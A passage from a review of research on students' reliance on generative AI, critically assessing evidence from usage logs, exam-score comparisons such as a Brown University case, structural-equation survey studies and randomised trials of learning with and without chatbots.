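| Linear Algebra, spring (final mostly on computation) | 4 | 94.3 to 99.7 | 58.2 to 79.2 | −0.18 to 0.52 |
| Linear Algebra, autumn (final mostly on concepts) | 3 | 91.3 to 99.8 | 48.7 to 51.2 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Calculus III | 2 | 97.1 to 99.1 | 52.7 to 57.3 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that homework kept some of its predictive value in Business Calculus but lost it in the more advanced courses, where a high mark reflected what the AI tool could do. Requiring handwritten homework did not help, probably because students can copy out an AI tool's worked solution.

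The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Wang and colleagues had no record of whether students used AI and no results from before ChatGPT, so they can't show that homework used to predict exam results better. When nearly everyone scores close to 100, homework marks can't separate strong students from weak ones, whoever did the work. Wang and colleagues call the negative correlation in one Linear Algebra class a "smoking gun", but those classes typically had 25 to 30 students, and a correlation of −0.18 in a group that small could easily be chance. The larger gap in the autumn also coincided with a change in the type of exam.

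### What the Brown scores cannot prove about one student

A dispute at Brown University shows what a better analysis of scores can and cannot establish. In spring 2026, an economics professor gave 86 students a take-home midterm, on which they averaged 96 out of 100. He then announced that the final would be supervised. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine skipped the final. The remaining 59 had averaged 95.7 on the midterm but averaged 48.8 on the final. The professor concluded that at least 50 students had used AI without permission. Others blamed the drop on test anxiety, a harder final or the loss of extra time.

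Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, point out that the averages can't settle the argument because several things changed between the exams. They looked instead at whether students kept their class rank. If the final was harder for everyone, scores should fall but stronger students should mostly stay ahead of weaker ones. When they simulated innocent explanations like this one, the correlation between scores on the two exams was roughly 0.4 to 0.7. In research that mostly predates modern chatbots, the correlation between the same people's supervised and unsupervised scores was 0.58.

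At Brown the correlation was 0.06. Topaz and Bahl compared this with the correlations they got by repeatedly shuffling the final scores among the students at random. In 95% of the shuffles, the correlation fell between −0.25 and 0.26, so the real result was consistent with a random pairing of midterms and finals. Their test would have detected a link of the predicted strength more than 90% of the time, but it would often have missed a weak one. These figures account for the many midterm scores of 100, which weaken a correlation on their own.

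The result is strong evidence that the midterm and the final did not measure the same thing, but it does not show why. Widespread use of AI on the midterm could explain it, and so could a final that tested very different skills. Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which no one cheated but the two exams measured unrelated abilities, and 41% of these classes looked at least as extreme as the real one. They know of no public account describing the final as covering different material, but that information does not come from the scores.

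The scores are even weaker evidence about any one student. Suppose a student scored 98 on the midterm and 51 on the final, a drop of 47 points, which is about the class average. The student may have copied the midterm from a chatbot, or may have worked honestly with 11 hours available and then panicked in a three-hour exam. Another student may have used AI on the midterm, studied hard afterwards and done well on both. Topaz and Bahl also fitted a model that gave a weight of 0.965 to unrelated pairs of scores, but they warn that this does not mean 96.5% of students cheated. The same model gave such pairs average weights as high as 0.85 in simulated classes without any cheating.

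The professor had another kind of evidence. Many papers proved one result with the same roundabout argument, and ChatGPT produced that argument when he gave it the question. This is still not proof, since students may have studied together. But unlike a correlation, it gives students something they can usefully respond to, because a teacher can ask them to explain the argument.

### Do students know how much they rely on AI?

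Researchers can also use records to test self-reports directly. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, randomly assigned 342 undergraduates in China to answer 24 reasoning questions alone, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and a short reflection exercise. The exercise asked students to give their own reason for an answer, identify which parts of the AI's explanation rested on evidence, and say what would make them reject its recommendation. All students gave a first answer before getting any help, and those with ChatGPT rated its influence on them after each question.

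Students who used ChatGPT without the reflection exercise accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations, compared with 39.7% among those who reflected. Without reflection, students' ratings of ChatGPT's influence had a correlation of only 0.24 with whether their final answers matched its recommendations, compared with 0.51 with reflection. Ren concludes that students tend to underestimate their reliance and that reflecting makes them more aware of it.

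The first part of that conclusion is doubtful. Ren counted any final answer that matched ChatGPT's as reliance, even when the student had already given that answer before seeing ChatGPT's. The weak correlation may therefore come partly from the measure. The ratios by Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem.

The published figures also conflict. Ren reports that the final answers of students without the reflection exercise matched ChatGPT's 59% of the time, but the other figures imply a match rate of at least 80%. ChatGPT was wrong on 33.7% of questions, and students followed it on 62.4% of those, or 21% of all questions. That leaves at most 12.7% of questions on which students were right and ChatGPT was wrong. Since students were right on 72.4% of questions overall, both they and ChatGPT must have been right on at least 59.7%. Adding the 21% on which students followed a wrong answer gives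 at least 80%. Ren may have instead reported the share of questions on which students changed their answer towards ChatGPT's, which was 58.6%.

Ren's comparison of the ratings with the behaviour also cannot show that students in general underestimate their reliance. It converts both to standardised scores, which show only how a student compares with the other students, so it can suggest only that one group underestimates more than another. The effect of reflection on accepting wrong advice does not depend on any of these comparisons and is the study's firmest result.

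### Records and surveys compared

Once a university runs the tool, it can easily collect records in bulk. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) draws on logs covering 77,543 enrolled students, while the largest survey it uses for comparison had 5,894. Interpreting the records takes longer. At Purdue, three staff members each spent about eight hours reviewing the students Argus had ranked highest, whereas a survey of the same class would take minutes to score. The reviews took that long even though Argus cut the typical one from 10 minutes or more to about a minute and a half.

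Surveys also have a privacy advantage because students can answer anonymously. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) studied a class of 120. More than 25% of those who answered an anonymous survey admitted to AI plagiarism, but only one student agreed to an interview. Chat logs can reveal far more than an interview, including personal matters unrelated to the course. Researchers should therefore ask for consent, as Jin and colleagues did, and store the logs without names.

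Protecting privacy makes records less informative. In the introductory programming course described in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), software recorded every time a student pasted text into the code editor, but not the source of text copied from outside the editor. Pasting increased when the course began to allow AI, which suggests that AI use increased too, but the pasted text could also have come from a website or the student's own notes. The survey provided some of the missing information, with 27 of 92 students reporting that AI had written code for them.

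The biggest gap in these records is AI use on another device. A student can photograph a question with a phone, read the answer and type it in slowly, and neither the university's chatbot logs nor a record of pastes would show anything unusual. Low reliance in a log may therefore mean that students use little AI or that they use a different tool. Surveys can ask about every tool, but students may not admit to using one. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it, though some may have been telling the truth, since the signs could have been wrong. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) adds that students' answers may reflect what they feel able to disclose, so under-reporting could be worse in courses with stricter rules.

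False accusation is a risk mainly with records, because they can identify individual students. Among the 150 Purdue students with the highest H-scores, staff found the evidence against four too weak to pursue. Some had pasted in code and comments from the assignment description, and others had probably programmed before. Software that claims to detect AI writing can wrongly flag students far more often. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers, while classifying essays by American eighth graders almost perfectly.

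Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting results only for groups and keeping individual scores away from anyone who awards marks. A teacher worried about one student can ask them to explain or redo part of the work without AI.

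## Judging surveys that link over-reliance to learning

Chat logs and exam scores are hard to collect, so many claims that over-reliance harms learning rest on surveys. Researchers ask several hundred students about their AI use and their learning, then publish a diagram with arrows from AI use to learning. In most of these studies, every number in the diagram comes from comparing students' self-reports, even though the arrows suggest cause and effect.

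### How answers become arrows

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities. They proposed that students who trust AI use it more, and that students who use it more think less about their coursework. Their method, a form of structural equation modelling, works in five steps:

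1. The researchers combine each student's answers to a group of statements into one score, such as a score for trust in AI. They put all the scores on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. They draw arrows between the scores, guided by theory. Here one arrow runs from trust to AI use and another from AI use to critical thinking.
3. Software estimates a coefficient for each arrow. The coefficient from AI use to critical thinking was −0.41, so a student one standard deviation higher on AI use scored about 0.41 standard deviations lower on critical thinking. If several arrows lead to the same outcome, each coefficient compares students who are equal on the others.
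4. The researchers multiply coefficients to get the strength of a longer route. Trust to AI use was 0.64, so the route from trust through AI use to critical thinking was 0.64 × −0.41 = −0.26.
5. The software repeats the analysis on thousands of random resamples of the respondents (5,000 in this study). The spread of the results shows how precise each coefficient is.

None of these steps tests which way an arrow should point. If two scores correlate at −0.41 and the diagram contains nothing else, the coefficient is −0.41 in either direction. The data would fit equally well with a theory that students who think less critically turn to AI more.

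### Surveys that found less thinking or lower achievement

In a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, students who used AI more reported less of all three habits measured: reflection, or monitoring one's own understanding (coefficient −0.66), critical thinking (−0.41) and the need to understand why something works (−0.21). These links did not differ significantly between students in earlier and later years, or between those with more and less experience of AI. Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, so the model predicts that they think less about their coursework.

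Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may be in a "cognitive debt cycle", in which handing over thinking to AI makes them less able to do it, so they hand over more. A single survey can't test a cycle, and this one recorded no grades or test results. Some of the published figures are also wrong. The estimate of −0.21 has a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.34, which is probably missing its minus signs. Another estimate, −0.39, falls outside its own range of −0.54 to −0.45. These errors don't overturn the general pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

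Jia, Pan and Neary (2025), in *Effect of GenAI Dependency on University Students’ Academic Achievement*, surveyed 418 undergraduates in Liaoning Province, China. Students who scored higher on AI dependence reported lower achievement (a correlation of −0.384) but higher academic self-efficacy (0.224). Jia and colleagues conclude that dependence creates "false self-efficacy". Showing that confidence is false requires a measure of what students can actually do, but the study measured achievement largely through 11 questions in which students judged their own knowledge, skills and critical thinking. Jia and colleagues also list grade averages as part of the measure, but they don't explain how they combined the two, and they state that all their core variables were self-reported.

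The false-confidence argument also depends on which variables the model adjusts for. Students with more self-efficacy reported higher achievement (a correlation of 0.222). The link became negative (−0.193) only after Jia and colleagues adjusted for AI dependence, gender, subject and year of study.

Jia and colleagues' table of correlations contains a more serious problem. Year of study has a correlation of 0.838 with how caring students find their teachers and 0.779 with self-efficacy. Two scores that correlate this strongly with year of study must also correlate with each other, at 0.31 or higher. The paper reports −0.428. Jia and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and say that they checked the data, but the three figures can't all be right. Year of study also has a correlation of 0.779 with achievement, so year alone should account for about 61% of the variation in achievement,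 but their model, which includes year and four other predictors, accounts for only 41%.

Siva, Jeyam and Gandhi (2026) are more cautious in *Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students*. They surveyed students at a government medical college in Tamil Nadu, India, and analysed the 695 who used generative AI. Students who were more dependent on it had lower critical thinking scores (a correlation of −0.248). After adjusting for age, gender, year of study and urban or rural background, they found that each additional point on the five-point dependence scale was associated with a critical thinking score about 1.5 points lower, on a scale from 20 to 100. Dependence and these background factors together accounted for 6.7% of the variation in critical thinking scores.

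The critical thinking scale measures students' self-reported habits and attitudes, not how well they reason. Siva and colleagues acknowledge that students with weaker critical thinking may depend more on AI, and that dependence is only one of several factors. Their dependence scale also includes a section on negative consequences, such as a perceived decline in academic performance. Researchers who correlate such a scale with grades will find some harm partly because the scale already includes perceived harm. This probably does not explain the result here, since the section on negative consequences had the weakest link with critical thinking (−0.157).

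A similar overlap affects a survey by Hui Zhao and Huijuan Gu of 487 undergraduates in Henan Province, China. Petrova (2026), in *How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students’ ability to learn*, reports that students who used AI "thoughtlessly" had lower self-efficacy, motivation and ability to direct their own learning. The thoughtless-use scale includes a statement about feeling that AI is more capable than oneself at learning and solving problems, and the self-efficacy scale includes "I believe that I can independently master complex learning content". A student who lacks confidence would tend to agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, whether or not they had copied answers.

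Zhao and Gu also compared men and women. Thoughtless use was more strongly linked to low motivation among men, and to low self-efficacy and weak self-direction among women. But nearly 80% of respondents were women, so the comparison depends on about 100 men. Despite the headline, Petrova notes that students with low self-efficacy may simply be more likely to use AI thoughtlessly.

PsyPost's *Too much ChatGPT* describes a study of students in Pakistan that did collect grades, though students reported their own. The study linked AI use to lower grades. But students gave their cumulative grade average in the last of three waves, so it included grades from before the AI use that was supposed to have lowered them. The study also found that conscientious students used AI less. Conscientious students tend to earn better grades, so heavier users could have lower grades even if AI had no effect on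 grades.

### Surveys that found benefits or mixed results

Alqahtani found that students who were more dependent on AI had higher academic self-efficacy, with a coefficient of 0.25 after adjusting for hours of AI use and other factors. Adding dependence to the model raised the share of variation explained from 39% to 44%. Students who used AI for one to four hours a day had lower self-efficacy than those who used it for less than an hour, but those who used it for more than four hours did not differ significantly from the lightest users. Alqahtani also asked for students' grade averages but left them out of the model, so the study can't show whether the confident, dependent students were doing well academically.

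*Does generative AI dependence foster creativity?* reports that sports undergraduates who depended more on AI scored higher on creativity and on flow, the feeling of being fully absorbed in an activity. Both links were stronger among men.

Four surveys that relate AI dependence to academic self-efficacy, including Zhang's (2026) *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students*, differ on whether the link is positive or negative.

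| Study | Students | Link between dependence and self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Alqahtani | 227 in Riyadh | Positive (0.25 after adjustment) |
| Jia and colleagues | 418 in Liaoning, China | Positive (correlation of 0.22) |
| Wu and colleagues | Undergraduates at one university in southwest China | Negative (correlation of −0.46) |
| Zhang | 428 at five universities in eastern China | Negative |

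The studies also disagree about whether dependence on AI affects self-efficacy or the reverse. Jia and colleagues assumed that dependence affects self-efficacy, reasoning that finishing tasks with AI makes students feel capable. Zhang assumed that self-efficacy affects dependence, reasoning that students who doubt themselves feel more stress and find AI more useful. Both effects could occur at once, and their relative strength could differ between universities. The studies also used different scales.

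A single score can also hide that its components relate to an outcome in opposite directions. *Self-regulation is key to lowering overconfidence in Artificial Intelligence* (University of the Basque Country, 2026) describes a survey of 404 education students. Students with clearer goals trusted AI's answers more, while those who persevered and learned from their mistakes were less likely to accept the answers uncritically. A total score for self-regulation would have hidden this difference. The university's account gives no coefficients, and the outcome was confidence in AI, which is closer to trust than to reliance or learning.

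### How answering style can create a correlation

An answering style, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, can make two scores correlate even when the things they are meant to measure are unrelated.

Suppose a reliance scale and a learning scale each have a loading of 0.5 on answering style. A loading is the correlation between a score and the thing that influences it, so style accounts for 0.5² = 25% of the variation in each scale. The other 75% has nothing in common:

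- Reliance score = 0.5 × style + a part unrelated to learning
- Learning score = 0.5 × style + a part unrelated to reliance
- Correlation between the two scores = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

With 400 respondents, a correlation of 0.25 has a test statistic of 0.25 × √398 ÷ √(1 − 0.25²) = 5.15. Anything above about 3.3 gives p < 0.001, so the researchers would report a highly significant link between reliance and learning even though it came entirely from how students answer questionnaires. A correlation of only 0.10 would be significant at the 0.05 level, and loadings of about 0.32 are enough to produce one.

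A tendency to agree with survey items makes correlations more positive, so it can't by itself explain why dependent students report less critical thinking. A wish to look good can, because students who want to seem conscientious may overstate how carefully they think and understate how much they depend on AI. If that wish had a loading of 0.5 on critical thinking and −0.5 on dependence, it would create a correlation of −0.25, almost exactly what Siva and colleagues found. Their survey did not measure this wish, so the calculation shows only that it could produce a link of that size. If dependence does reduce learning, a tendency to agree could also hide the harm by cancelling out the negative link or turning it positive.

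Researchers often check for this problem with Harman's single-factor test, which puts all the questionnaire items into one analysis and measures how much of the variation the first factor explains. If that factor explains less than 50%, they usually conclude that the problem is not serious. In the example above, if each scale had ten items that correlated at 0.5 with one another, the first factor would explain about 34% of the variation. The study would pass even though its only finding came from answering style.

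The first factor explained 30.8% of the variance in Jia and colleagues' survey and 26.6% in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, so both passed the test. It explained 50.2% in Alqahtani's survey, and he states that the test can't rule out the problem. He also found that a model with separate factors for dependence and self-efficacy fitted much better than a one-factor model. This is good evidence that the scales measure different things, but answering style could still account for some of the link between them.

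A better solution is to take the outcome from another source, such as exam marks from the university. Researchers who can't do this can add a few questions on an unrelated subject. If the answers to those questions correlate with the rest of the survey, answering style is a likely reason.

### A checklist, applied to one study

A reader can ask six questions about any survey that links reliance to learning:

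1. Is the outcome a grade or test result, or the students' own impression?
2. Could weaker or less motivated students simply use more AI?
3. Do the scales measure different things?
4. Could answering style account for the link?
5. Does the link have the same sign before the researchers adjust for other scores?
6. Do the published figures agree with one another?

*From enhancement to over-reliance*, by Li Gao, Yanli Sun and Safeer Ullah Khan, is a useful test case because its design looks stronger than most. The researchers surveyed students at Chinese universities in three waves, a month apart. They began with 771 usable responses and analysed the 623 students who completed all three waves. These were their main results:

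| Arrow | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| AI literacy → critical evaluation of AI output | 0.893 |
| Critical evaluation → effective AI use | 0.567 |
| Self-regulated learning → effective AI use | 0.399 |
| Effective AI use → AI over-reliance | 0.612 |
| Effective AI use → sustainable learning performance | 0.871 |
| AI over-reliance → sustainable learning performance | −0.205 |

Gao and colleagues describe a paradox. Effective AI use improves learning, they argue, but also makes students over-rely on AI, which harms learning.

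**The outcome is self-reported.** The study measured "sustainable learning performance" by asking students to rate statements such as "I am able to retain and use what I learn over time". The researchers adapted the scale from a 2012 study of leadership and performance in organisations, and they acknowledge that they had no grades or retention tests. They also interviewed 15 teachers, whose opinions supported the model, but one of the sample questions asked whether AI improves students' understanding or leads to dependence, two of the effects the study set out to find.

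**Weaker students may use more AI.** The researchers did not measure students' earlier grades or ability. One over-reliance statement is "I find it difficult to perform academic tasks without AI support", and a student who finds academic tasks difficult in general could easily agree with it. The three waves also don't show which came first, because students answered the questions on over-reliance and learning performance in the same wave. If the researchers had measured both every time, they could have tested whether over-reliance in one month predicted worse learning in the next, or the reverse. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* describes such a design, which tracked students' AI use and self-efficacy over 14 teaching days to test for links in both directions.

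**Some scales overlap.** The coefficient of 0.893 between AI literacy and critical evaluation is very high. AI literacy was the only predictor, so it explained 0.893² = 79.7% of the variation in critical evaluation. The effect size, f-squared, compares the variation a predictor explains with the variation left unexplained. Here it is 3.916, and researchers usually call anything above 0.35 large.

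Similar wording is the most likely reason the coefficient was as high as 0.893. One AI literacy statement is "I know how to evaluate whether AI-generated information is accurate", and one critical evaluation statement is "I evaluate whether AI-generated information is reliable". The result therefore does not show that teaching AI literacy would make students check AI output more. Among the Peruvian students surveyed by León Luyo and colleagues, the direct coefficient from AI literacy to responsible use was 0.243. Including the indirect effect through self-regulated learning, the total was about 0.52, which is substantial but much lower than 0.893.

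The nine statements that measure "Effective AI use" describe what students use AI for, such as "I use AI to generate initial ideas or outlines for my assignments", but not whether the use was effective. Daniel, who had a chatbot write his essay, could agree with most of them. The paradox may therefore show only that students who use AI for more things also say they rely on it more, which is much less surprising.

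**Answering style is a plausible explanation for what the scales have in common.** Spacing the waves a month apart reduces the effect of a passing mood but not of a lasting tendency to agree. Gao and colleagues report that the first factor in Harman's test explained 37.2% of the variation in the 47 items. Another of their tables seems to analyse the scores on the seven scales, and there a single component accounts for two-thirds of the variation. The scales may have that much in common because AI use shapes all of them, or because of answering style.

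**The link with learning changes sign.** The coefficient from over-reliance to learning performance is −0.205, but it compares students who are equal on AI use. The simple correlation also includes the link through AI use:

−0.205 + (0.871 × 0.612) ≈ +0.33

The figure is approximate because the model also included multitasking, and the researchers do not report a separate coefficient from multitasking to learning performance. The figure implies that students who said they relied on AI more also said they learned more. The harm appears only when comparing students who use AI for equally many things, and it is small. The reported effect size of 0.044 means that over-reliance explains a little over 1% of the variation in learning performance beyond what the other scores explain.

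The study's overall estimate for AI use is positive, at about +0.75, so it doesn't support an argument against using AI. This total combines a direct path of +0.871 with an indirect path through over-reliance of 0.612 × −0.205 = −0.125.

Gao and colleagues' second test for answering style uses a variance inflation factor (VIF), which is 1 ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a scale's variation that the other scales explain. They treat values below 3.3 as safe, and report 2.454 for critical evaluation and 3.236 for effective AI use. These values conflict with the paper's other results. AI literacy alone explains 79.7% of the variation in critical evaluation, so the VIF for that scale must be at least 1 ÷ (1 − 0.797) = 4.9. For effective AI use, the model's R² of 0.865 implies a VIF of at least 7.4. Both are above 3.3, so on these figures the study fails the test, although the paper reports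 that it passes.

A check on whether the scales are distinct has the same problem. It estimates how strongly two scales would correlate if the answers contained no random error, and values close to 1 suggest that they measure the same thing. The paper reports 0.761 for AI literacy and critical evaluation, but the observed correlation is 0.893, and removing random error can only raise it. Given the reliability of the two scales, the value should be about 0.96, which is above the limit that Gao and colleagues cite (0.85 or, more leniently, 0.90).

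They also appear to have interpreted their multitasking result backwards. They conclude that effective AI use benefits frequent multitaskers less, but the interaction coefficient is positive (0.113), which means it benefits them more. The slope for effective AI use would be about 0.98 for students one standard deviation above average on multitasking and 0.76 for those one standard deviation below.

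These conflicts may come from reporting mistakes rather than the data, and the researchers could resolve them by publishing the scores. Until then, the study supports only the conclusion that, among these students, those who used AI for more purposes also reported relying on it more and learning more.

### Disputes over published survey papers

Weak survey evidence can seem stronger when other papers cite it. Gao and colleagues, Jia and colleagues and Siva and colleagues all cite a 2025 paper by Michael Gerlich, *AI Tools in Society*, on how people pass mental work to AI. In a study of 666 people of different ages that combined a survey with interviews, Gerlich found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. As with the student surveys, the main objection to reading this as proof of harm is that people who think less critically may choose to use AI more. The study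 is reasonable evidence that frequent AI use and weaker critical thinking go together, but later surveys that cite it to explain their own correlations are supporting one correlation with another.

A separate dispute concerns the accuracy of the data. In April 2026, the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a study by Sarah Baldeo, the founder of a consulting firm, of 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada who did work-like tasks with AI. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reports that three researchers at the University of Bern, Sandra Grinschgl, Ian Hussey and Malte Elson, raised questions about it. Grinschgl wrote that the results as reported "appear to be mathematically impossible". The critics also pointed out that:

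- the bars in one chart did not match their labels
- the paper lacked a statement of ethics approval
- about 600 participants were reportedly senior leaders or executives, who are very hard to recruit
- the title mentioned executive function and cognitive harm, neither of which the study measured

Other readers found a reference to a paper that does not exist.

Baldeo has answered some of these points. She gave the journal evidence that a Canadian ethics board had approved the study, and the editor described the missing statement as an oversight. She attributed the problem with the chart to a rendering error and supplied a corrected version, and she offered a different paper by the same first author as the correct reference. She also wrote that the study was descriptive and exploratory and did not claim causal effects or cognitive decline. Elson and his colleagues still questioned whether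 the study could have been carried out as described.

The journal was still investigating the paper when Retraction Watch reported the case in June 2026. Anyone citing the paper should first check whether the journal has corrected or retracted it. Its participants were working adults doing simulated work tasks, so even if its findings were fully confirmed, they would provide little evidence about what students learn.

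## Testing learning without AI: trials and long-run data

Surveys can't show whether relying on AI makes students learn less or struggling students rely on it more, but a randomised trial can. Researchers randomly choose which students get AI while they study or practise, then give everyone the same test without it. Random assignment gives each group a similar mix of struggling and stronger students, so if one group does clearly better, access to AI is the likely reason.

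These trials measure the effect of giving students AI, whatever they do with it. Some will ask for explanations, some will copy answers and some will ignore the tool. The results also depend on whether the tool gives answers or only hints, what the comparison group has instead, and how soon students are tested.

### Trials in which people did worse once AI was gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots in maths classes at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions, on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, describes what each group had:

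- GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT.
- GPT Tutor, a similar interface with safeguards, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.
- Textbooks and other ordinary materials, with no AI.

Students with GPT Base, an unrestricted chatbot, solved more practice problems than students with only their books. But on a closed-book test without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Students with GPT Tutor largely avoided that loss. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and so learned less.

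The trial assigned the chatbots to groups at random, so the difference between the groups' results is some of the best evidence that giving students answers caused the harm. The evidence is imperfect because GPT Tutor also had teachers' input on the material, which may have improved its help. GPT Tutor's result was also modest. It avoided the harm, but the published summary does not report that its students did better on the test than students with textbooks alone.

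In the essay-revision experiment by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT led to better essays but no greater gain in knowledge. This does not show that ChatGPT did any harm. Each of the four groups had only about 29 students, so a simple comparison of two groups would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The experiment could therefore have missed moderate gains or losses in knowledge.

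*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with much larger samples. The researchers recruited 1,222 adults in the United States through an online research platform for sessions of about 15 minutes. The AI group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had loaded the chatbot with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

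People could also press a button to skip a problem. Their pay did not depend on correct answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct on the unassisted test: AI group | Correct: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
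| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the gap. Liu and colleagues kept only people who had solved at least three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions could do this with the chatbot's help but not alone, so the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, leaving a stronger comparison group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead selected people using a short test beforehand, which removed about 12% of each group. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping became too small to rule out chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up therefore rests more on the reading experiment, which was the smallest of the three.

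Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to find unaided work slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do alone. Annoyance at losing the AI may also have contributed. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to account for this by also giving the comparison group a sidebar, with worked solutions to problems they had already done, and then removing it. But losing those solutions is much less frustrating than losing an AI that answers everything.

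The experiments are also weaker evidence about learning than the percentages make them seem. Most adults were taught fractions years ago, and the test came immediately after practice, so the scores reflect what Soderstrom and Bjork call performance rather than learning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

Two other trials address that question more directly. Liu and colleagues cite Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), a randomised trial of knowledge retention, as evidence of lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. In the other, software engineers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant did worse on an unassisted test.

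### Trials in which students learned more with AI

Some trials, however, have found that AI improved learning. In one of the strongest, Kestin, Miller and colleagues' *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), first-year physics students at Harvard learned from an AI tutor that the researchers had designed using teaching principles. The comparison group had a class taught by active learning, in which students work on problems instead of only listening. According to Strömberg, Lei and Wu's *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), the students with the tutor learned more in less time.

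The comparison was demanding because active learning is already a good way to teach. The result also shows that students who spend less time don't always learn less. A student with an AI tutor may spend less time waiting for the rest of the class or puzzling over a badly worded explanation. Strömberg and colleagues accept the finding but point out that it comes from a well-designed tool and highly motivated students, and that combination will be rare among students using a general-purpose chatbot at home.

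Contractor and Reyes tested ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. At the start, students answered only 30% of the questions on their topic correctly. One group could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library, and the other could also use a logged-in ChatGPT account. Everyone then took a five-question test without any help. About a week later, they answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

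Students without AI access answered 56.3% of the first test correctly, and students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, students without access answered 49.5% correctly, and the gap was 5.1 points. Each gap was about 0.27 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 trials of educational programmes in which the median effect was 0.10. Graders also gave the AI group's second essays about 0.4 points more out of 10 for style and for relevance to the question, but the ratings for accuracy, evidence and structure did not differ clearly.

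The trial has four strengths that the others lack: supervisors watched the students, chat logs recorded what they asked, 97% came back for the second session, and nobody had told them to expect another test. The AI group spent about as long on the task as the other students, but less of that time drafting and more of it reading and searching, which is a plausible reason they remembered more.

It also has weaknesses. Students who had AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to 2.2 of the 6.7 points. Gains were close to zero for the quarter of students with the lowest grades or entrance test scores. A five-question test is also a rough measure of understanding.

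Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the AI users, based on their chat logs, by whether the chatbot mostly worked with the student, for instance by explaining ideas, or mostly did the work. About half were in the first group and a third in the second. The table gives each group's gain over students without AI, in standard deviations.

| Measure | AI worked with the student | AI did the work |
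|---|---|---|
| First essay, written with AI | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| First test, without AI | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Second essay, without AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Second test, without AI | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Students who had AI do the work wrote much better first essays, but that advantage vanished when they wrote alone. The difference in test scores is less clear. The second group still scored 0.19 higher a week later, but none of the four figures from the second session is statistically significant by the usual standard. The groups were also small, with roughly 36 and 23 students. The trial is good evidence that the essay gain came from the chatbot, and weaker evidence that having AI write leads students to remember less.

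Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 13 other randomised experiments in which people used AI to learn and then took an unassisted test. The average gain was 0.18 standard deviations. Some experiments found losses, including the one with GPT Base in Turkey (−0.19). The gains often came from tools that coached learners. An AI tutor that drew on the course textbook raised exam scores by 0.34, and teacher-guided classroom practice raised them by 0.21 to 0.26.

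This average deserves more weight than most pooled figures on AI in education because every experiment in it removed the AI before testing, which many studies do not do. Cognitive Resonance's *The 50 Percent Problem* cites a Stanford analysis that found that only about 20 of more than 800 studies on AI in education had a design that could show cause and effect. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, a journal has withdrawn a widely read meta-analysis by Wang and Fan that reported positive effects on learning.

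The Middlebury trial is limited as evidence about ordinary study because its students gained nothing by finishing early. They could not leave until 50 minutes after the session began, whereas a student at home can stop as soon as the chatbot has produced an answer. With or without AI, students in the trial spent about 32 minutes on the task. Contractor and Reyes therefore describe their result as learning per unit of time, and say it does not imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

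### Thirty months of school records from China

Strömberg and colleagues studied 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in nine schools in one county in central China, about 90% of the county's secondary students. The local education bureau supplied homework marks, the times students opened and submitted assignments, and monthly closed-book exam results. In June 2025 the bureau also asked the students whether they used generative AI and when they had started. Almost none had used it in late 2022, and about 80% had by the time of the survey.

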